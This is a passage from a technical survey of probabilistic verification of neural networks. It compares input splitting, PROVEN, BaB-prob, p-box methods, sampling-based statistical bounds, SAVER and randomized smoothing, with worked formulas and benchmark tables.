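Cutting a box in half ignores where the safety boundary runs, so Li and colleagues choose the cuts by sampling. Their method takes the undecided box with the most probability, runs the network on random points in it, and discards most of the points whose outputs are far from the boundary. It then fits a regression tree, a statistical model that divides a space into boxes, to the remaining points. Each box in the tree becomes a new box for CROWN to check. The samples affect only where the cuts go, so the final bounds remain sound.

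On nine ACAS Xu networks, the new method left 1.5% to 7.6% of the probability undecided after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, a 2023 tool that follows the separate linear pieces of a ReLU network, left 4.6% to 12.0% undecided on the same networks after 145 to 747 seconds.

In a test by Li and colleagues, plain input splitting failed to finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. Boetius and colleagues had useful bounds within seconds, but the tests differ. Li and colleagues required every undecided box to hold at most 0.001% of the probability, and their version of input splitting always cut the longest side. In another test, they stopped plain splitting and the regression trees after 30 minutes and compared the bounds. On two of the nine networks, plain splitting reached almost the same gap as the regression trees but took about 20 times as long. On the other seven, its gap was two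 to six times as large.

Verification quickly becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. On four problems involving a rocket-landing controller with 9 inputs, the regression-tree method left between 8% and 65% of the probability undecided, while ProbStar left between 36% and 83%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method still has exponential growth in the worst case.

### PROVEN: one linear bound

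The method in *PROVEN* (2018) doesn't split anything. It uses LBP to find a linear function that lies below the safety score f throughout the input region:

f(x) ≥ a·x + b.

Whenever the linear function is positive, the score is positive too, so

P(f(X) > 0) ≥ P(a·X + b > 0).

If the inputs are independent Gaussians with means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ, then a·X + b is also Gaussian, and the right-hand side equals

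Φ( (a·μ + b) / √(Σ aᵢ²σᵢ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. (The linear bound may fail outside the region, so any probability there has to be subtracted.)

This calculation lets random errors cancel, which a box can't do, as the earlier sum of 1,000 weights showed. Suppose the linear bound for an image is m minus the sum of the errors in 784 pixels, and each error is uniform between −ε and ε. A worst-case proof needs ε to be at most m/784, but the sum of independent errors exceeds about 60ε with a probability of only 0.01%. A proof that the image is safe with 99.99% probability therefore works up to about m/60, which is 13 times as large. The real gain is smaller, because the linear bound loosens as ε grows. *PROVEN* does report certifying larger changes than worst-case analysis by giving up 0.01%. (It describes the remaining 99.99% as a confidence,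 but the figure is the probability that a random input is safe.)

The drawback is that LBP cannot tighten a loose linear bound. Suppose the safety score is 0.5 − ReLU(z), where z is uniform between −1 and 1. The score is positive when z is below 0.5, so the true probability is 0.75. LBP replaces the ReLU with the line (z + 1)/2, which gives a lower bound of −z/2 on the score. This bound is positive only when z is negative, so LBP proves only that the probability is at least 0.5.

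### BaB-prob: splitting on the sign of a neuron

In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras remove this looseness by splitting on whether a neuron's weighted sum is negative. In the example, if z is negative, the ReLU returns 0 and the score is 0.5, so this case contributes its whole probability of 0.5. If z isn't negative, the score is 0.5 − z, which is positive for z between 0 and 0.5. This adds 0.25, for an exact total of 0.75.

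Two branches are still enough if z is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, because the split follows the slanted surface where z = 0. Boxes of pixel values could only approximate that surface.

A branch is a list of assumptions about signs. Let A be the neurons that the branch assumes to be non-negative and B those it assumes to be negative. Under these assumptions, LBP gives linear lower and upper bounds on the score f and on each neuron's weighted sum y, here marked L and U. The probability that an input belongs to the branch and is safe lies between

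p_low = P( fᴸ(X) > 0, yᴸᵢ(X) ≥ 0 for all i in A, yᵁⱼ(X) < 0 for all j in B )

and

p_up = P( fᵁ(X) > 0, yᵁᵢ(X) ≥ 0 for all i in A, yᴸⱼ(X) < 0 for all j in B ).

The lower bound counts an input only if the pessimistic limits satisfy every condition, while the upper bound counts it if the optimistic limits do. Each input belongs to exactly one branch, so adding the bounds over all branches gives bounds on P(f(X) > 0). The method keeps splitting the branch with the largest gap between its bounds until the total lower bound reaches the required probability or the total upper bound falls below it.

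The completeness proof relies on the network having finitely many neurons. If the method never stopped, it would eventually fix the sign of every unstable neuron in every branch. The network would then be linear in each branch, so LBP would make no error and the lower and upper bounds would coincide, which would make the method stop. This argument puts no practical limit on the running time, since a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons could have up to 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, branches.

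The proof also assumes exact probabilities, which are difficult to compute. A branch is a region cut out by many slanted planes, and its probability has no simple formula like the one for a box. Boetius and colleagues say this is why neuron splitting is hard to use for probabilistic verification. Wang and Tsiotras instead estimate each probability by Monte Carlo integration with 100,000 random inputs. Their certificates are therefore statistical, although the method would be sound with exact integration. They calculate a confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁴ for more than 99.5% of the problems they solved.

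Splitting into more branches makes this confidence harder to reach. By the paper's formula, the estimated lower bound has to exceed a threshold of 0.95 by about 0.003 if all the probability is in one branch. If the probability is spread over many small branches, each with its own random inputs, the bound has to exceed the threshold by about 0.013, because the sampling errors add up. The program also repeats the check as it runs and stops when the result is good enough. This raises the chance of a false pass, so the true confidence is probably somewhat lower than the stated figure.

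### Few inputs and many inputs

Wang and Tsiotras compared the methods on problems from VNN-COMP 2025, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. They added Gaussian noise to an input and asked whether the output was safe with a probability of at least 0.95. Each method had 120 seconds per problem, and the table shows the share it settled. The last column gives the better of two versions of BaB-prob.

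| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | Input splitting (PV) | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 20.0% | 100% | 95.0% |
| acasxu | 5 | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| cersyve | 2–5 | 0% | 91.7% | 100% |
| safenlp | 30 | 35.3% | 41.5% | 99.8% |
| relusplitter, MNIST | 784 | 18.75% | 18.75% | 100% |
| relusplitter, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 76.7% | 46.7% | 93.3% |
| cifar100 | 3,072 | 49.0% | 7.0% | 57.0% |

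Input splitting did much better on acasxu, where a network has 5 inputs to split and 300 hidden neurons. The order reversed on the MNIST problems, where input splitting took 97.5 seconds on average. We would expect that average if it settled 18.75% of the problems almost at once and timed out on the rest, so the splitting itself seems to have contributed nothing.

PROVEN, which does no splitting, sometimes settled more problems than PV, which splits the input. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, PROVEN settled 70% of the problems, compared with 33% for PV and 100% for BaB-prob. PV's bounds have to cover the corner of a box where all the pixel errors combine, whereas PROVEN gives that corner almost no weight.

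The best order for splitting neurons depends on the network. One version of BaB-prob works through the layers from first to last, so LBP makes no error in the neuron being split. The other scores each neuron by how much a split should improve the bound and skips those whose own bounds are too uncertain. On an MNIST network with ten fully connected layers of 256 neurons, the first version settled 97% of the problems and the second settled 63%. On a convolutional network with 32 channels, the first settled 53% and the second 83%.

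The tests on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Wang and Tsiotras trained themselves were fairly easy. For each image they tested only one randomly chosen wrong label, and the noise was small. On MNIST, they scaled it so that 99.7% fell within a ball of radius 0.02. If this means an ordinary sphere in 784 dimensions and pixel values run from 0 to 1, each pixel's standard deviation is about 0.0007, a sixth of one grey level. Their version of PV processed only 4 to 8 boxes at a time in the main tests. Larger batches might have raised its scores on problems with few inputs, but would hardly matter with 784.

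### Unbounded inputs and the choice of width

Gaussian noise is unbounded, but LBP usually needs a bounded region. PROVEN and BaB-prob therefore require the user to first fix a confidence region that contains a share 1 − δ of the input probability. This brings back the trade-off between how much probability the region captures and how tight the bounds are.

A single ReLU is enough to show this. Let z be a standard normal variable and let the safety score be 3 − ReLU(z), so the true probability of a positive score is 0.9987. On the region from −λ to λ, LBP bounds the ReLU from above by the line (z + λ)/2. Within this region, the score is then provably positive only when z is below 6 − λ.

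| Region | Probability in the region | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| −4 to 4 | 0.9999 | 0.977 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.999999 | 0.841 |

The best region ends at λ = 3. BaB-prob could recover the lost probability by splitting on the sign of z, but in a large network a wider region means more neurons to split.

The probability outside the region also limits what the proof can show. If the region contains 99.7% of the probability, no sound lower bound can exceed 0.997. If the verifier cuts off the distribution at the edge of the region and rescales it, a result of 0.95 for the truncated distribution guarantees only 0.95 × 0.997, or about 0.947, for the original one. Wang and Tsiotras truncated the distribution this way when they checked the methods on very small networks.

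As with weight boxes, a box over more inputs must be wider to hold the same probability. To hold 99.7% of the probability of independent Gaussian inputs, it must extend 3.4 standard deviations from the mean for 5 inputs and 4.6 for 784. Li and colleagues begin with a bounded set that holds more than 99.999% of the probability.

PV can avoid this choice by splitting an unbounded input at 0 and then cutting outwards at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The outermost pieces may stay undecided, but they soon hold so little probability that they barely affect the result. Wang and Tsiotras nevertheless treated PV as a method for bounded inputs in their comparison.

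### Uncertain input distributions

So far we have assumed that the input distribution is known exactly, which is rarely true of a real sensor. A probability box, or p-box, replaces it with a lower and an upper limit on the cumulative distribution function and includes every distribution between them. Suppose an error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The probability that the error is negative then lies between 0.46 and 0.54.

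For calculations, researchers often replace a p-box with a list of intervals, each with a probability, without specifying how that probability is spread within the interval. For example, an input might have a probability of 0.5 in [0, 1], 0.3 in [0.5, 2] and 0.2 in [1, 3]. If values up to 2 are safe, the first two intervals are entirely safe and the third is undecided, so the probability of safety is between 0.8 and 1. Input splitting counts safe and undecided boxes in the same way, but here the intervals may overlap, and more splitting can't remove uncertainty about the distribution itself.

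The inputs may also depend on each other in unknown ways. If five independent inputs each stay in their normal range with probability 0.9, all five are in range at once with probability 0.59. Without independence, that probability could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9.

In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) give each interval a range of probabilities rather than a single one. They also set lower and upper limits on the copula, the function that describes how the inputs depend on each other. They then derive rules for passing these ranges and limits through a network's layers. The resulting bounds hold for every distribution and form of dependence that fits the limits.

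The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Adding a neuron's inputs requires one interval for every combination of the input intervals, so five inputs with 10 intervals each give 100,000 intervals for a single neuron. If the first layer has 50 of these neurons, a neuron in the second layer would need up to 10²⁵⁰ intervals. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not yet implemented the method, and expect to need ways of merging intervals.

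Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, pass samples instead of sets through a ReLU network. An earlier set-based method gives guaranteed bounds for p-boxes, but the sets make them conservative. Chwiałkowski and colleagues prove that if the samples cover the input p-boxes densely enough, their outputs represent the output uncertainty accurately, and they bound the remaining error. They tested the method on ACAS Xu, both as a verifier and as a way to estimate how conservative the set-based bounds are. The number of samples needed to cover a space evenly still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so ACAS Xu, with only five inputs, is a favourable case.

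### Finding the safe inputs

An engineer can't locate a network's failures from their probability alone. Two networks may both be unsafe on 2% of inputs, one in a single small region and the other in many scattered places. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, set out to list the safe regions. They suggest this list could help engineers repair the unsafe areas by retraining.

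An exact list would also give the exact share of safe inputs, so finding it is at least as hard as the #P-hard counting problem. Marzari and colleagues therefore look for boxes with sides at least ε long that together cover as much of the safe set as possible. A small ε lets the boxes follow the safety boundary closely, but it can make the list very long.

ε-ProVe uses input splitting but replaces the proof for each box with a test. It runs the network on n random inputs from the box and records the lowest and highest safety scores. If the lowest score is at least 0, it marks the box as safe. If the highest is below 0, it marks the box as unsafe. Otherwise, it splits the box. This avoids the looseness of IBP and LBP, but the true range of scores may be wider than the sampled one, so a box marked safe can still contain unsafe inputs.

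If all n samples are safe, we can say with confidence 1 − Rⁿ that at least a fraction R of the box is safe. Marzari and colleagues illustrate the rule with only two samples, whose scores are 5 and 8, and mark the whole box as safe. Two samples give only 75% confidence that at least half of the box is safe, so a serious application needs many more. A guarantee that covers all the boxes together also needs higher confidence for each box.

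A sound verifier can be faster than a statistical one and also give tighter bounds. Boetius and colleagues ran ε-ProVe on the three ACAS Xu networks in the earlier table to get upper bounds on the share of unsafe inputs with 99.9% confidence. It returned 3.61%, 0.73% and 4.52% after 65, 20 and 57 seconds. PV had sound upper bounds of 2.92%, 3.31% and 4.13% after 10 seconds, so it was faster on all three networks and tighter on the first and third. In a larger comparison, PV was both faster and tighter in 13 of 36 cases.

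## How many samples does a purely statistical guarantee need?

A verifier can draw networks from the posterior instead of using weight boxes, then check each one and put a confidence interval around the share that pass. The number of draws depends on the precision and confidence the user wants, not on how many weights the network has. But the result has a small chance of being wrong, and proving a very low failure rate takes a great many draws.

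### Counting draws

If p̂ is the share of N independently drawn networks that pass, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that p̂ is off by more than ε:

Prob( |p̂ − P_safe| > ε ) ≤ 2·e^(−2Nε²).

Let δ be the chance of error that the user accepts. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for N gives

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.01, N is 26,492, which is enough samples to put the estimate within one percentage point of P_safe with 99% confidence. N grows much faster with precision than with confidence. Halving ε quadruples N to about 106,000, but cutting δ to 0.0001 less than doubles it, to about 49,500.

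The formula doesn't depend on the number of weights, so 26,492 draws are enough for a network of any size. A larger network only makes each check slower. But with weight boxes of a fixed margin, the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of weights.

Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, a P_safe of 0.5, where the verdicts vary most. Far fewer draws are enough when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is r or more, the chance that N draws all pass is at most (1 − r)ᴺ. Once this is below δ, a run without failures shows with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is below r. This takes

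N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − r).

The next table compares the two counts at 99% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Draws, if none fails | Hoeffding, with ε equal to that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 265 |
| 1% | 459 | 26,492 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 2.6 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.6 trillion |

The zero-failure test is strict enough that it can reject a network distribution that meets the limit. If the true failure rate is 0.5% and the limit is 1%, 459 draws will still include at least one failure about 90% of the time. The user can't then keep drawing until the test passes, because each extra check adds another chance of passing by luck. A user who decides beforehand to allow one failure needs 662 draws.

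The Clopper-Pearson interval handles any number of failures. If K of N draws pass, its lower limit is the smallest P_safe at which the probability of K or more passes is at least δ. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) expresses this limit as the δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters K and N − K + 1, which standard software can compute. If all N draws pass, the limit is δ^(1/N), the same as in the zero-failure rule. If 95 of 100 pass, the limit at 95% confidence is 0.898, compared with 0.828 from the one-sided Hoeffding inequality.

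The Clopper-Pearson interval is slightly wider than necessary. Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that its lower limit can never exceed δ^(1/N), even if every network is safe. He adds a random number to the calculation, which makes the error rate exactly δ and gives the best possible interval. For 100 passes out of 100 and δ = 0.001, the ordinary limit is 0.933 and a typical randomized one is 0.940. But with the randomized method, two people with the same data can get different limits.

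### Verifying each sampled network

Cardelli and colleagues take this approach. For each network they draw, they use a conventional verifier to find the worst input in the whole region T. They check either whether any input in T changes the label probabilities by more than a set amount or whether any input changes the label itself.

Hoeffding's formula requires 292 draws to estimate the true probability within 0.075 with 92.5% confidence. Each draw requires a slow proof, so to stop sooner, the procedure computes a 95% confidence interval for the probability after every verdict. It puts this interval into a formula based on a tighter bound by Massart, which gives the number of draws needed if the probability lies in that interval. Sampling stops once that many draws have been made. At most 171 draws are enough if the interval lies entirely below 0.1, and at most 181 if it lies entirely above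 0.9, which saves about 40% of the proofs.

The resulting guarantee is fairly loose, since an estimate of 0.95 shows only that the true value is at least 0.875. If they had fixed the number of draws at 181 and every network had passed, the zero-failure rule would have given a lower limit of 0.986 at the same confidence.

The conventional verifier limited the experiments more than the sample count did. Cardelli and colleagues tested a network with 512 hidden neurons that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. Their verifier could not handle changes to the whole image, so they varied only a small patch in each of two images. With HMC and a Gaussian posterior, the estimated robustness fell gradually as the region grew. With dropout it fell abruptly from 1 to 0, which suggests that the sampled networks were nearly identical in this respect. The three versions had similar test accuracy.

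For the full set of digits and for a traffic-sign network with about 4.3 million weights, the researchers replaced the verifier with gradient-based attacks. The limit of 292 draws stayed the same despite the larger network, and the analysis took an average of 120 seconds per image. But the resulting safety estimates measure how often a particular attack fails. The true probability of safety may be lower, because an attack can miss a bad input.

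### Why testing sampled inputs isn't enough

Testing each sampled network on random inputs from T would be much faster than verifying it on all of T, but it can miss unsafe networks, because P_safe counts a network as unsafe if it has even one bad input. If the bad inputs fill a share s of T, a network passes M random tests with probability (1 − s)ᴹ. For s = 10⁻⁹ and M = 10,000, this is 0.99999. If every network in the posterior has bad inputs filling this share of T, P_safe is 0, but nearly all the sampled networks pass, so the estimate is close to 1. Drawing more networks would narrow the confidence interval around this wrong estimate.

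Sampling more inputs doesn't solve the problem either, because s can be arbitrarily small. In an image with 784 pixels, a bad region that spans half the permitted range of every pixel fills only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶, of T. An attacker who follows the gradient may still find that region in a few steps.

A fast but incomplete verifier is safer than testing sampled inputs because it may fail to prove a safe network safe, but it won't pass an unsafe one. Suppose IBP proves 900 of 1,000 sampled networks safe, an attack finds a bad input for 40, and 60 remain undecided. Counting the undecided networks as unsafe gives a valid lower limit on P_safe, and counting them as safe gives a valid upper limit. With 99% confidence, P_safe then lies between 0.87 and 0.98. Verification with IBP is also easier here than with weight boxes, since each sampled network has fixed weights and only the inputs vary.

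### SAVER and random inputs

Testing sampled inputs is valid when the claim is about random inputs. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolbox that checks whether the output of a fixed network falls in a safe set with a required probability, 1 − Δ. The toolbox treats the network as a black box, so it also works on a simulation that contains a network.

For every sampled output, SAVER computes the signed distance to the edge of the safe set, which is negative inside the set and positive outside. If too many outputs fall outside, the toolbox calculates how far to enlarge the set. If all the outputs lie well inside, it can shrink the set. The user can choose between two methods.

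One method uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Its sample count is the same as Hoeffding's, but it bounds the error for all distances at once, so one set of samples can assess every possible enlargement. The other method, scenario optimization, moves the edge of the set to the most extreme sample. With confidence 1 − β, it needs

N ≥ (1/Δ) · e/(e − 1) · (ln(1/β) + 1).

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues used 99.9% confidence in all three examples. The last column of the table gives the zero-failure count. That many samples is enough for scenario optimization here because the method adjusts only one number.

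| Example | Required probability | DKW samples | Scenario samples | Zero-failure count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, heavy-tailed inputs | 0.999 | 3,800,452 | 12,510 | 6,905 |
| Noisy image of a 7 | 0.99 | 38,005 | 1,251 | 688 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 0.9 | 381 | 126 | 66 |

In the first example, the output had to stay within 20,000 of the origin. Both methods verified this requirement and shrank the set's radius, DKW to about 767 and scenario optimization to about 16,221. Scenario optimization gave a larger radius because it has to include the largest value in the sample, and the inputs followed a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values.

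The DKW set is much smaller partly because its guarantee is weaker. SAVER picks the distance at which 99.9% of the samples fall inside, but that estimate may be off by 0.1 percentage points, so the guaranteed probability is only 99.8%. The difference is larger for the aircraft, where the allowed error was 10 percentage points, so a set that contains 90% of the samples is guaranteed to contain only 80% of the outcomes.

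The number of samples matters when each one is slow to produce. In the aircraft example, a network steers a simulated Cessna along a runway using noisy camera images, and the aircraft must be within 1 metre of the centre line after 100 metres. Running the simulator 381 times took two hours. The system did not meet the requirement, and SAVER widened the limit to 1.9 metres with DKW and 2.25 metres with scenario optimization.

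### Randomized smoothing

Sampled inputs can also support a claim about every input in a region if the user changes the classifier. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, run the original classifier on each copy and return the most common label. The guarantee applies to the classifier that results, not to the original one.

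Moving the input a little shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote can't change much. Suppose the original classifier gives label A to a noisy copy with probability p. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible classifier with this p has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. If the input moves by a distance r, the probability of label A falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ),

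where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This probability stays above one half as long as r is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

No change shorter than R can alter the majority label. The proof requires no assumptions about the network, so the method works for very large networks.

Nobody can calculate p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the majority label and another 100,000 to find a Clopper-Pearson lower limit on that label's probability, with δ = 0.001. Even if all N copies agree, the lower limit is only 0.001^(1/N), so the sample count caps the certified radius.

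| Noisy copies N | Highest lower limit on p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.3σ |

Each tenfold increase in N adds less to the radius than the one before. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a radius of 4σ needs roughly 10⁵ samples, and the formula gives about 218,000. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the images harder to classify. In the ImageNet tests, the best noise level for a radius of 0.5 gave 67% ordinary accuracy and 49% certified accuracy. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. A radius of 1 covers an attacker changing one colour value across its full range, or ten values by 80 out of 255 each.

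Certifying a single ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds. The original classifier also has to cope with noise, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that certified accuracy drops sharply if that classifier was trained only on clean images.

### Using fewer noisy copies

Many inputs don't need 100,000 copies. If 90% of an input's copies receive the same label, 100,000 copies give a certified radius of about 1.26σ, and 1,000 give about 1.11σ. Using fewer copies reduces the radius more when the vote is nearly unanimous, because the cap on the radius then matters.

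Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, derive scaling laws for this loss and conclude that using 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples reduces the radius only a little. They also extend smoothing to models that answer questions about images. A second model, called the oracle, sorts the answers into "harmful" and "harmless", and the majority category is the label.

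Seferis and colleagues prove that the ordinary lower limit remains valid when the oracle makes mistakes, provided its error rate is below one half and is the same in both directions. Such errors pull the observed share of harmless answers towards 50%, which makes the certificate more cautious. If the error rates differ, the observed share can be too high. For example, if 80% of answers are harmless and the oracle labels a tenth of the harmful ones harmless but makes no other mistakes, the observed share is 82%.

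Voráček reduces the count by letting the user stop early. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed beforehand. A confidence sequence provides an interval after every sample, and all the intervals are correct at once with probability 1 − δ. It can be built by updating the interval only after 2, 4, 8, … samples and allowing the k-th update an error probability of δ/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to δ.

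His other version places imaginary bets on the verdicts. For each candidate value of p, it plays a game that would be fair if that value were correct. A gambler is unlikely to win much in a fair game, so the method rules out a value once the bets against it have multiplied the starting money by 1/δ. On CIFAR-10, the betting version needed an average of 531 samples to decide whether an input was robust at radius 0.5, and 2,130 at radius 2. An earlier adaptive method needed 1,976 and 4,623. The guarantee for each input is as strong as with a fixed sample.

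Two methods from 2026 avoid most of the sampling at deployment but give a weaker guarantee. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict the outcome of the noisy vote from the clean image. They measure how much this network overestimates the majority probability on a separate set of images, and subtract a fixed correction from all later predictions. One run of this network replaces up to 10,000 runs on noisy copies, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing. The computation saved makes up for the training after about 100,000 queries.

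The error probability in RRISE applies to a random image from the same source as the calibration images. Some kinds of image may have a higher error rate, and the guarantee doesn't cover images that an attacker has already altered.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) does cover altered images. Its method, ProxC, approves an input if the classifier is confident enough on one noisy copy. ProxC sets the confidence threshold by running the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and limiting how often the quick test approves an image that the full certificate rejects. This guarantees that, on average, an attacker can change the label and still get approval for at most 5% of inputs. Ordinary smoothing usually has an error probability of 0.1% for each input.

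On ImageNet, ProxC replaced 1,950 certification runs with one, but choosing the label still took 50 runs, so the total fell from 2,000 to 51. ProxC certified 56.1% of images at a radius of 0.14, compared with 70.1% for ordinary smoothing, and 29.0% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 54.7%. Running the full certificate on every image that ProxC's quick test rejects recovers the lost share, but the process is then only 2.4 times as fast as ordinary smoothing.

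### Posteriors stored as a list

Checking a sampled network with fixed weights is the same as checking a weight box of width zero. Under a continuous Gaussian posterior, a single weight vector has probability 0, so even a million safe vectors give a sound lower bound of 0 on the probability of safety, though they can still support a statistical bound.

The zero-width boxes of Wicker and colleagues give a sound bound for a finite list of vectors, such as an HMC posterior, but the bound holds only for that list.

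A user may want to extend the result to the distribution that the list approximates. In the earlier example of 900 passes in 1,000 vectors, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit would be 0.87 at 99% confidence if the vectors were independent draws from that distribution. But HMC generates each vector from the previous one, so the draws aren't independent. If the list held only as much information as 100 independent draws, the limit would fall to about 0.8. Either limit would mean little if the HMC run had missed part of the posterior, and the list alone may not reveal that.

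### Statistical and sound guarantees compared

Wicker and colleagues argue that statistical bounds may not be enough in safety-critical settings because they can be wrong. However, reducing the chance of error takes relatively few extra samples. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 459 samples at 99% confidence and 2,062 if the chance of error is one in a billion.

Errors accumulate over many claims. Testing each of the 1.8 million regions in the collision-avoidance study at 99% confidence could produce up to 18,000 wrong results. Getting 99% confidence that all the results are correct takes 1,892 draws per region instead of 459, a correction that sound bounds don't need.

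A statistical bound also relies on independent draws from the same distribution the deployed system uses. A flaw in the sampling code could invalidate the result, and more draws wouldn't reveal the flaw. The Monte Carlo integration in BaB-prob relies on the same assumption.

The statistical estimate approaches the true P_safe as N grows, provided the verifier can decide whether each sampled network is safe. With an incomplete verifier, the lower limit approaches the share of networks that the verifier can prove safe. An estimate from weight boxes may not approach P_safe, because a box of fixed width may never fit into parts of the safe set.

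Sound bounds have the greatest advantage over statistical tests when the acceptable failure rate is tiny. A statistical test needs 4.6 billion draws without a failure to show with 99% confidence that fewer than one network in a billion is unsafe. For a posterior with 1,000 independent Gaussian weights, a verifier would show the same with certainty if it could prove safety for a single box extending 7.2 standard deviations either side of each weight's mean.
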